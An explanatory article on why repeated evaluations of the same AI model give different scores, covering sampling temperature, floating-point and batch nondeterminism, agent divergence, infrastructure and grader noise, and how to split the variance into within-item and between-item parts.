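# Measuring run-to-run variance and drift in repeated AI evaluations

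## What is being measured when an AI evaluation is run more than once?

In an AI evaluation, software gives an AI system a set of questions or tasks, scores each result according to a rule and reports the average. Developers use evaluations to compare models and to judge whether a new one is fit for release. They and outside testers may repeat the tests later to check that a model still behaves as it did. Two runs of the same test on the same model seldom give exactly the same results. Yet many evaluation pipelines treat a language model as deterministic, meaning that it always returns the same output for the same input. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review for the machine learning conference ICLR, links this assumption to unstable benchmarks and unreliable comparisons between models.

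### How a language model produces an answer

A large language model takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place:

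P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

A model and a prompt define a probability distribution over all possible answers, and any single answer is one draw from it. Every token affects the ones after it, so a different token early on can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different answer.

A setting called temperature controls how widely the draw spreads over the candidate tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 these become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at temperature 2 about 47%, 33% and 19%. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, which in theory removes all randomness. In practice, commercial models still give varying answers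 at that setting because of the hardware and software that run them, as the AI company Thinking Machines notes in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, unless the low temperature is itself the object of study, because it changes the model's behaviour as well as the noise. In one of his examples, a model takes a true/false test on which its chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between one third and 1, so its expected score is 67%. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above one half and always gets the others wrong, which raises its expected score to 75%.

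### Items, runs, scores and the harness

An *item* is one question or task in an evaluation. A *run* is one pass of a model through all the items, with one attempt at each unless stated otherwise. The *score* is the average result over the items in a run, usually the share answered correctly. The *harness* is the software that prompts the model, runs its tools and scores its answers. These terms vary between publications. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an item a task and an attempt a trial. It also distinguishes the evaluation harness, which administers and grades the test, from the agent harness, which lets the model act through tools. According to the guide, a test of an agent measures the model and the agent harness together, so a change to either can change the score.

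A model's success rate varies from item to item. It may solve one item nine times in ten and another only half the time. Items with rates near 0% or 100% give the same result in almost every run, while the model is equally likely to pass or fail an item at 50%. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models five attempts each at 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model's five attempts all succeeded or all failed on about 80% of the problems, so all the variation between runs came from the rest.

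That movement can still reverse a ranking. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a benchmark that repeats reasoning tests many times, the top model beat its nearest competitor in only 88% of head-to-head runs. A single run of each model would have had roughly a one-in-eight chance of missing the better model's lead.

### Three questions about the same numbers

Suppose a model scores 50% on a test on Monday and 46% on Friday. An evaluator might want to know how much an unchanged model's scores vary between runs, which they can measure by running the same model many times under constant conditions and reporting the spread in points. Or they might ask how close 50% is to the model's true score, the average over an unlimited number of attempts. Answering that requires an interval around the score and a decision about which items the true score covers. They might also ask whether the model changed between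 Monday and Friday. That requires a yes-or-no decision with known chances of error, which nobody can make well without an estimate of how much an unchanged model's scores vary.

The answer to one of these questions is often mistaken for the answer to another. Ten runs on the same items can agree to within a point even though a different set of equally good items might have given a result several points away, so their agreement doesn't show that the score is precise. Conversely, a small change can be detectable even when the interval around each score is wide. If the same items appear on both dates, their difficulty affects both scores alike and largely cancels in the comparison. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, compare this to a medical study that tests the same patients before and after treatment.

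### The benchmark as the whole target, or as a sample

A benchmark is a widely used evaluation with a fixed list of items. One can treat those items as everything that matters, or as a sample from a larger population of similar tasks. Miller takes the second view, treating the items as random draws from an unseen "super-population" and the score as an estimate of an underlying skill. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on the benchmark's own items *benchmark accuracy* and performance across the wider population of similar items *generalized accuracy*.

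Two imaginary models that both average 50 correct answers out of 100 illustrate the difference. Model A has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly, while Model B always answers the same 50 items correctly and fails the other 50. From run to run, A's score typically moves by about 5 points and B's stays the same. If only these 100 items matter, a single run measures B's performance exactly. But if they are a sample from a larger set of tasks, half of which B can solve, B might score 45 on one new sample of 100 and 54 on another, and its score would vary as much as A's. A's variation is entirely *within-item variance*, the variation between attempts at the same item, while B's is entirely *between-item variance*, the variation in success rate from item to item. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls these prediction noise and data noise.

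Real tests show milder versions of the same contrast. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes work by Keller and colleagues, describes a group of models that averaged roughly 83% on both word problems about simple tables and a test of logical fallacies. The models were more consistent on each individual table problem than on each fallacy problem, but their success varied more from one table problem to the next.

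Wang holds that a fixed set of items is the right target only in special cases, such as a driving theory test with published questions or a list of important unsolved problems. That seems correct for claims about ability, but a fixed set is easier to justify for monitoring than Wang allows. An evaluator who repeats the same items can detect a change in the system without assuming anything about other tasks. They need such an assumption to say how far the change extends beyond the test.

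An interval suited to a fixed benchmark can be badly wrong for new problems, and vice versa. Zhou and colleagues examined the effect of treating five runs on 99 problems as 495 independent results. For new problems, the resulting interval is about half as wide as it should be, because five attempts at one problem provide less information than attempts at five different ones. For the fixed benchmark, it is about twice as wide as it should be, because it counts stable differences in difficulty as random variation. With intervals suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in their ranking were too close to separate.

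### Standard error, false alarms and power

Model A has an even chance of answering each of the 100 items correctly, so its score varies like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. Its expected score is 50, and the standard deviation of the number correct is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. This is the *standard error* of its score, the typical distance between a measured score and the value it estimates. About 95% of runs land within 1.96 standard errors of the expected value, here between 40 and 60. Miller recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. In this example, it shows that a rival's score of 52 is little evidence that the rival is better, because Model A's own score often varies by more than 2 points.

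Suppose that long experience has established the 50% success rate and the evaluator suspects a decline. A *hypothesis test* starts by assuming that nothing has changed (the null hypothesis) and fixes in advance which results would be too unlikely under that assumption. For example, the evaluator might report a decline whenever a run yields 41 correct answers or fewer. An unchanged model scores that low by chance in about 4% of runs, which is the rule's *false alarm rate*. Statisticians call a false alarm a type I error. Many papers accept a rate of 5%. Kübler and colleagues use this figure too, but note that it has no deeper meaning.

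*Power* is the probability that the test detects a real change of a given size. It depends heavily on the number of items. The table compares the 100-item rule with a similar rule for 1,000 items, which indicates a decline when 473 or fewer answers are correct.

| True success rate now | Chance of an alarm, 100 items | Chance of an alarm, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 4% | 5% |
| 48% | 10% | 34% |
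| 45% | 24% | 93% |
| 40% | 62% | over 99% |

An evaluation with 100 items misses a five-point drop in a model's score about three times in four, so a finding of no significant difference may only mean that the evaluation was too small. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, therefore insists on separating a failure to find a change from evidence that there is none. To provide that evidence, the evaluator must declare beforehand how large a difference would be acceptable, then show that the true difference is smaller.

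The example takes the old success rate as known. If the baseline is instead a single run of model A, both scores fluctuate, and the standard error of their difference rises to about 7 points.

### Drift in the score and drift in the outputs

*Drift* is a change over time in the output distribution of what is nominally the same model or system. Either drift or a change in score can occur without the other. Suppose an item asks for 12 × 12. In January the model replies "144" and the harness marks it correct. In February the model gives the same reply, but somebody has edited the harness to accept only replies that begin with "Answer:", so the harness marks it wrong and the score changes without drift. If instead the harness stays the same and the model begins to write a page of working before it arrives at 144, the outputs have drifted but the score has not changed.

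Changing how answers are marked can alter a score more than most changes to the model do. Singh took a single model's outputs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and changed only the filter that extracts the final answer, which raised the score from 23.2% to 56.6%. In Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), which covers 3,751 models, a better answer checker raised mathematics scores by 4.66 points on average. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled because the old checker could not read their usual answer notation. When another language model does the marking, updating that judge can have the same effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), all five changes of judge version made the marking of the same essays harsher or more lenient by more than chance would explain.

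The test items can also change, and scores from before and after such a revision come from different tests. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes corrections to a test of office tasks that raised the score of GPT-4, a model from 2023, from 49% to 57%. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the new version of the research group Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

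Singh supplies the clearest evidence that outputs can change while the score stays the same. He collected 1,707 published comparisons between a language model and a compressed copy, which stores its numbers less precisely so that it needs less computing power to run. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these the models had answered different items correctly. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 items, 34 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right. Exact ties are more likely on small tests, as Singh concedes, and a compressed copy is not the same model at a later date. But gains and losses on individual items cancel out in the same way over time. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, gave two successive versions of the Qwen model ten attempts at each of 2,000 items. The score rose by 2.8 points, while 15.3% of the items became reliably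 easier for the model and 12.7% reliably harder. Among the items that changed, the median shift was nine attempts in ten.

As long as the items and the harness stay fixed, the expected score depends only on the output distribution, so a genuine change in the expected score means the outputs have drifted. But the outputs can drift without changing the expected score. An evaluator who has kept the old outputs can rule out a change in marking by scoring them again with the current harness.

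### Why this matters for safety

A safety test might check whether a model refuses to help with a weapon. Its result describes the system on the day of the test, including the model, its instructions and the software around it. A provider can change any of these without renaming the product. Cacioli cites an early case in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. If the rate at which a model refuses dangerous requests fell by a similar amount, the earlier safety result would no longer be a useful guide to the current system. Anthropic advises developers to continually run a suite of tasks that their agent almost always passes, so that they can notice a decline. Such a suite can miss rare failures. If an update raises the chance of a dangerous answer from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, a test of 100 prompts will still produce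 no dangerous answers 37% of the time.

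## Why does the same model give different results on the same task?

Some of the variation is deliberate. At any temperature above zero, the software draws each token at random, so two attempts at the same item can diverge as soon as more than one token is reasonably likely. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same value, or *seed*. Even with a fixed seed or a temperature of zero, answers usually differ between runs, because the probabilities from which the software chooses also shift slightly.

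### Rounding errors and other users' requests

A computer stores each number with a limited count of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines illustrates this with 0.1 and 10²⁰:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change any digit of 10²⁰ that the computer keeps, so it is lost before the subtraction. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the result is 0.1. The same problem occurs with less extreme numbers. Thinking Machines took eight numbers that should cancel out exactly, shuffled and added them 10,000 times, and got 102 different totals, all very close to zero.

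Thinking Machines rejects the usual explanation for why a language model's outputs vary at temperature zero, which is that a graphics processor (GPU) works on the parts of each sum in the model's computation in parallel and adds them in whatever order its cores finish. Some GPU programs do add in order of arrival, but the ones that compute a language model's next token normally don't, because programmers have found ways to avoid it with little loss of speed. When the company multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, the results matched to the last bit every time.

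A server saves time by processing requests from many users together in a batch, and the batch changes from one request to the next. If the batch is large, every core stays busy even when each computes whole sums by itself. If the batch is small, that would leave cores idle, so the software may split each sum across several cores and combine the partial results. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding. The server would return exactly the same outputs if it received the same set of requests, but a user controls only their own request, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.

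A computation is *batch-invariant* if the result for one request doesn't depend on how many others share the batch. Thinking Machines rewrote the kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order at every batch size. It then gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. With the default kernels, the model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. The answers were all identical until token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

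The deterministic software was slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the default software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one of the kernels.

### Number formats and long chains of reasoning

The order of addition matters more when the number format keeps fewer digits. Models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that reserves 7 bits for the significant digits. FP16, also a 16-bit format, reserves 10, and the 32-bit FP32 reserves 23. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, BF16 can represent only steps of about 0.008. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to about 1.008. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives exactly 1, because each addition rounds back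 down. In FP32 both orders give the same total.

To measure how such errors affect scores, they ran four models at temperature zero under 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The tests were AIME'24 (30 competition mathematics problems), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and three sets of programming problems. The table gives the standard deviation of the score across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, for the two mathematics tests.

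| Model | AIME'24: FP32 | FP16 | BF16 | MATH500: FP32 | FP16 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 0 | 5.74 | 9.15 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 0 | 6.00 | 4.60 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 1.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 0 | 1.71 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 1.30 | 1.92 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.94 |

In FP32, the standard deviation was at most 0.8 points on each of the five tests. Thinking Machines quotes a passage from this paper as an example of the mistaken explanation about cores finishing in random order. But the experiment fits the company's account well, because Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware and the batch size, and both can change the order of addition without any randomness in timing.

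A rounding error changes the output only when two candidate tokens are almost equally likely. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the top two candidates were "know" and "have". One configuration gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two runs continued with different words. Many of these differences are harmless, but some change the rest of the reasoning and the final answer. Reasoning models are more exposed because they generate more tokens, and Yuan and colleagues found that the probabilities of their top two candidates are often very close. In BF16, the length of the first model's answer to the same AIME problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across configurations.

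The size of the test also matters. On AIME'24 each problem is worth 3.33 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points corresponds to fewer than three problems. Changing the hardware moved this supposedly deterministic score about as much as deciding each of the 30 problems by coin toss would, which gives a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 2.7 problems, or 9.1 points. The 9.15-point estimate comes from 12 configurations and is itself uncertain by roughly a fifth. On MATH500 the same model's standard deviation was about a ninth as large. The larger number of problems would account for a factor of four, and the rest probably reflects easier problems, on which different lines of reasoning more often reach the same answer.

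Yuan and colleagues also argue that low precision adds noise when the evaluator samples at a non-zero temperature and averages over several runs, but their evidence for this is weaker. On MATH500, averages of four runs varied more in BF16 than in FP32 for all four models, though by no more than about 0.6 points. On AIME'24, the first model's 16-run averages had a standard deviation across configurations of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 runs, BF16 had the lower standard deviation, at 0.4 points against 0.7. Ordinary sampling would produce standard deviations of about this size on AIME'24's 30 problems even if the hardware never changed.

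Two servers that run the same model can also use different number formats. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16 on identical hardware at temperature zero. Repeated runs in the same format matched bit for bit, but switching formats changed the output for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the test. On 100 school mathematics problems studied in more detail, a small model's outputs differed on 59. In 30 of those, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 at the point where the outputs separated. Where the outputs agreed, the gap between the top two tokens was typically large. The total rounding error accumulated inside the model was about the same in both groups, so the size of that gap mattered more than the size of the error.

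Most of this variation did not show up in the scores. Qwen2.5-3B answered 27% of the problems correctly in one format and 28% in the other, yet 19% of the problems changed between right and wrong. The gains and losses nearly cancelled, as they did in Singh's comparisons of compressed models. The 19% may be unusually high because the model was so often wrong; a Llama model that solved 66% of the problems changed on only 2%. In a programming test, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical text in both formats for only 26% of the problems, but the pass-or-fail result was the same for 98%.

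### Early differences in agents

An agent works on an item in many steps. At each step, the model issues a command, and the harness runs it and adds the result to the model's context. If two attempts begin with different commands, the model soon has different information in each.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for an agent to fix. They tested three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, zero and the model developer's suggested value. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of each combination's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. That gap would grow with more runs, so the standard deviation is more useful. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

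Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, it moved the median point at which two attempts first differed from token 5 to token 56, which is still close to the beginning. It also cut that model's average score from 31.4% to 20.4% with one of the harnesses.

One task, adding a method to the Paginator class in the web framework Django, shows how a small difference between attempts can spread. Two attempts by Qwen3-32B at temperature zero were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first attempt then searched a single file and inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, examined more of the code and solved the task.

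Longer tasks offer more opportunities for runs to diverge. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work across several business applications, reports the largest variation on tasks that involve several applications and the smallest on single operations. On one multi-application task, the same agent earned 19 of 28 points in one attempt and none in another.

The spread between repeated runs on a particular task can exceed the differences between agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each result by AUC, the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Over 52 runs of each of six pairings of agent and model, the typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, while the averages of the best and worst pairings were 0.0095 apart. Comparisons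 based on three runs each put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Retraining a finished program changed its AUC by only about 0.0002, so scoring contributed almost nothing to the spread. The servers may have contributed, because the models ran on commercial endpoints, where the software version, load and routing can change at any time, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka could not hold these constant.

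*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that the range of 2.2 to 6.0 points is not universal, and advises evaluators to estimate the spread under their own conditions before treating a small difference as an improvement.

### Memory, time limits and networks

An agent's score also depends on the machine that runs its commands. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a test of this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, each with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. The company kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks constant and varied only the resources, in six steps from a strict limit at the recommended amount to no limit. The score rose by 6 percentage points from the first setting to the last.

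Two effects contributed. Under the strict limit, 5.8% of attempts ended in an infrastructure error, often because the system shut the task down when memory use briefly peaked. At three times the recommended resources, these errors fell to 2.1%, but the score barely moved because most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, as the extra memory allowed solutions that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large collection of Python packages, which works under a generous limit but runs out of memory under a tight one. Other models write the necessary mathematics from scratch and need little memory.

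The first effect makes results less reliable, and the second makes the test easier. A fixed limit may therefore add little variation between one lab's runs but still produce a constant gap between its scores and another lab's. The size of the gap depends on the test. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, Anthropic found that five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

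Time limits can also make results depend on server speed, because an agent completes fewer steps before the deadline when the model's server responds slowly. Anthropic's staff noticed that pass rates fluctuated with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, but they did not measure the effect. A model's developer can reserve hardware for its evaluations, but outside evaluators cannot easily do so. Anthropic advises outside evaluators to spread their runs over several times of day and several days. It also suggests being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points on agent leaderboards until the configurations are known to match.

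### Graders

The same output from an agent can receive different scores. Programming benchmarks usually grade by running tests, and some tests are flaky, meaning that they pass or fail depending on timing, the network or the load on the machine. To exclude them, *SWE-Bench++* (2025) runs each reference solution three times in separate containers and keeps only the items with identical results. This removes the worst cases, but a test that fails at random one time in twenty would still pass all three runs 86% of the time.

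Flaky tests can be a very small problem on a well-screened benchmark. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) regraded the code from 1,929 archived results on SWE-bench Verified, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one. Only two results were unstable, both on the same task. At that rate, flaky tests would affect about one item in every two runs of the full benchmark, far too few to explain the spread that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on it.

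Lasting changes were more common than flakiness. In 23 cases (1.2%), all six new verdicts contradicted the archived one. Nine of these involved tests that fetch a web page, which the isolated containers could not reach, and seven followed a revision of the list of required tests. The other seven, all on one task, did not recur on a second machine, and Ding and colleagues could not find the cause. Rebuilding the containers from scratch changed another 0.8% of verdicts. None of these changes altered the rankings they examined, but the rankings had wide margins, and the code came from only three software projects.

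Model judges are less steady. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models choose the better of two fixed answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the question. On the least stable question, 56% did, which was possible because judges could also declare a tie. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the disagreement but did not eliminate it. On average, it took a majority vote over 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. These figures overstate the random noise in a typical comparison, because Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality and also varied the order of the answers, which affected the verdicts.

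Other studies report very different levels of consistency. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), three runs of the best judge all agreed in only 61% of cases on a test of conversation quality. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reviews earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, by contrast, nine of 12 judges were reliable enough after reading an essay once. Essays of very different quality are easier to mark consistently than two nearly equal answers. The same study attributes 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated marks, depending on the judge, to its chosen sampling temperature of 0.7. But temperature had almost no effect on how harsh a judge was, and averaging more of a judge's marks makes the score more precise without removing its bias.

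### Repeatable outputs or averages?

An evaluator who wants less variation can make the computation repeatable or average over many runs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. In tests of 50 trials, normal mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs, while deterministic mode always produced one. Deterministic mode was about 34% slower than normal mode on average, compared with a 62% slowdown for the kernels Thinking Machines had published earlier. When released, it did not support models split across more than two GPUs, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token.

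Such averages can understate the slowdown on a shared server. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a deterministic answer forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut its throughput by 56%. The LLM-42 system instead generates tokens at normal speed, then checks the output of requests that need determinism and goes back where a check fails. This works well if few requests need determinism, but in an evaluation they all do, and *CoRun* (2026) found that LLM-42 is then slower than ordinary batch-invariant kernels. CoRun's own method, which pads every batch to a fixed size, was faster than LLM-42. The newest of these systems, *Detent* (2026), offers batch invariance at what its title calls "near-stock speed".

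Higher precision can also make outputs more repeatable, but FP32 needs roughly twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues store the model in 16 bits and convert each part to 32 bits just before use, which takes 34% less memory than full FP32 and is almost as stable. Du and colleagues recompute only the model's final step in FP32, and only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. This raised the share of identical outputs between formats from 41% to 63% and added less than 4% to the running time, but the benefit disappeared once a batch contained eight or more requests.

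All of these methods require control of the server, which testers who reach a commercial model through its endpoint do not have. Batch-invariant kernels guarantee the same result only on the same hardware and software. Neither these kernels nor higher precision can prevent variation caused by the network or the tools an agent uses.

A repeatable output is still a single draw from the distribution of possible answers. Suppose a model solves an item in 60% of attempts. With a fixed seed and deterministic software, it will either always solve that item or always fail it, so ten repetitions provide no more information than one about how often it would succeed with other seeds. Setting the temperature to zero does not help either, since the model then follows one path instead of showing its usual range of behaviour.

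Averaging over independent runs estimates the success rate, but halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. At the median spread that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, an evaluator would need about nine runs per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference, and 36 for a 1-point difference. Averaging also cannot correct an error that all the runs share, such as one caused by a tight memory limit or a harsh judge.

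Averaging over several runs is the better remedy when measuring performance. Yuan and colleagues recommend several sampled runs with error bars when there is enough compute, and FP32 when an evaluation must rely on one run at temperature zero. Determinism is more useful for finding faults, because if the same prompt, seed and hardware then produce a different answer, something in the system has changed. LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

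SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a seed for each request, even at temperatures above zero. So an evaluator who controls the server can give every run its own seed, average the results, and later reproduce any individual answer exactly.

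## How is run-to-run variance estimated and split into its parts?

An evaluator who has run a model several times on the same items can arrange the results in a table with a row for each item and a column for each run. Results differ between rows because some items are harder for the model than others, and within a row because the model handles the same item inconsistently. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, splits the total variance into these two parts.

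### The law of total variance

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Suppose an evaluator picks an item at random and the model attempts it once. Let Y be the result, 1 if correct and 0 if not. Let p be the model's success rate on that item and μ its average success rate over all items. Then

Y − μ = (p − μ) + (Y − p)

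The term p − μ depends on which item the evaluator picked, and Y − p depends on the luck of the attempt. Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term, 2(p − μ)(Y − p). For any particular item, p − μ is constant and Y − p averages to zero over many attempts, so the cross term also averages to zero. That leaves

total variance = average of (p − μ)² + average of (Y − p)²

= between-item variance + within-item variance

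When answers are scored right or wrong, an item with success rate p contributes p(1 − p) to the within-item average. This is zero if the model always passes or always fails the item, and peaks at 0.25 when p is 50%. The total variance always equals μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average score, so two models with the same average score have the same total variance, even if it splits differently into within-item and between-item parts.

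Another reason not to lower the temperature for steadier scores is that doing so can increase the between-item variance, which repeated runs cannot reduce. In an example from Miller, a model's success rates on a true/false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a between-item variance of 1/12 and a within-item variance of 1/6. At temperature zero every rate becomes 0 or 1, so the within-item variance disappears but the between-item variance triples to 1/4.

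Averaging over R runs divides the within-item variance by R, and averaging over N items divides both parts by N:

variance of the score = (between + within / R) / N

This formula treats the items as a sample from a larger population. If we only want to estimate performance on the benchmark's own items, the between-item part drops out and the variance is within / (N × R).

### Five items and four runs

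The table shows invented results for a model that attempts five items four times each.

| Item | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Share correct | Estimated within-item variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.2500 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.3333 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.2500 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Score or average | 60% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.1667 |

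Each figure in the last column is share × (1 − share) × R/(R − 1). The factor R/(R − 1), here 4/3, is needed because a few attempts lie closer to their own average than to the true success rate. With two runs the factor is 2, so leaving it out would halve the estimate of within-item variance. With one run the formula divides by zero, because a single attempt gives no information about consistency.

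To estimate the between-item variance, the evaluator starts with the spread of the shares. Their squared distances from 0.50 add up to 0.625, and dividing by N − 1 = 4 gives 0.1563. This is too high, because four attempts per item would produce unequal shares even if every item had the same true success rate. That effect adds within / R on average, so the evaluator subtracts it:

between = 0.1563 − 0.1667/4 = 0.1146

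For new items, the standard error of the 50% score is √((0.1146 + 0.1667/4)/5), or 17.7 points. This formula adds back the subtracted term, 0.1667/4, so an evaluator who wants only this standard error can calculate it directly from the spread of the shares. For these five items alone, the standard error is √(0.1667/20), or 9.1 points. Treating the 20 results as independent gives 11.2 points, which is too low for new items and too high for these five.

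The standard deviation of the four run scores, 20 points, is a simpler measure of run-to-run variation. The item-level figures give √(0.1667/5), or 18.3 points, for the same quantity, and this estimate is far more dependable. Wang simulated five runs of 100 items in which every result was a coin toss. Variance estimates based on the five run scores had about 500 times the variance of estimates based on the items, so their typical error was about 22 times as large.

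The item-level method assumes that luck on one item is independent of luck on another. A slow server or a tight memory limit can lower many results in the same run, and only the spread of the run scores reflects that effect. If this spread is much larger than the item-level method predicts, the evaluator should look for a cause that affected whole runs.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

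The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the total variance that lies between items:

ICC = between / (between + within)

The between-item share of total variance is also the correlation between two attempts at the same item. In the worked example it is 0.1146/0.2813, or 0.41. An evaluator who forgot to subtract within / R would get 0.48.

This mistake can make the ICC seem to fall as attempts are added. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave agents up to 64 attempts at each question from GAIA, a test that requires several steps and tools, and FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts. On GAIA's easiest level, their estimate of GPT-4o's ICC fell from 0.648 with two attempts per question to 0.561 with 64. They conclude that the ICC needs 8 to 16 attempts to settle on simpler tasks and at least 32 on complex ones. But their formula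 for the between-item variance omits the subtraction. This alone would raise an ICC of 0.56 to about 0.64 at two attempts, so it explains nearly all of the decline. A corrected estimate from two attempts would still be noisy, but it would not be consistently too high.

The ICC is also a poor measure of consistency. On GAIA's hardest level, figures from Mustahsan and colleagues imply that two attempts at the same question disagreed about 9% of the time for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-5. GPT-4o was more consistent because it nearly always failed, scoring 6.6% against GPT-5's 44.2%. But GPT-5 had the higher ICC, 0.629 against 0.304, because its success rate varied much more from question to question. Mustahsan and colleagues interpret the higher ICC as a dramatic improvement in consistency. They also recommend reporting the within-item variance, which measures consistency directly.

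The ICC determines how much information repeated attempts add. Treating all N × R results as independent understates the variance of the score by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (R − 1) × ICC

In the worked example this is 1 + 3 × 0.41, or 2.2, so the 20 attempts are worth about nine independent ones. Repeated attempts at one item are never worth more than 1/ICC independent ones, however many there are. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same formula to models that judge the same answer ten times. The ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and prompt, so ten judgments were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

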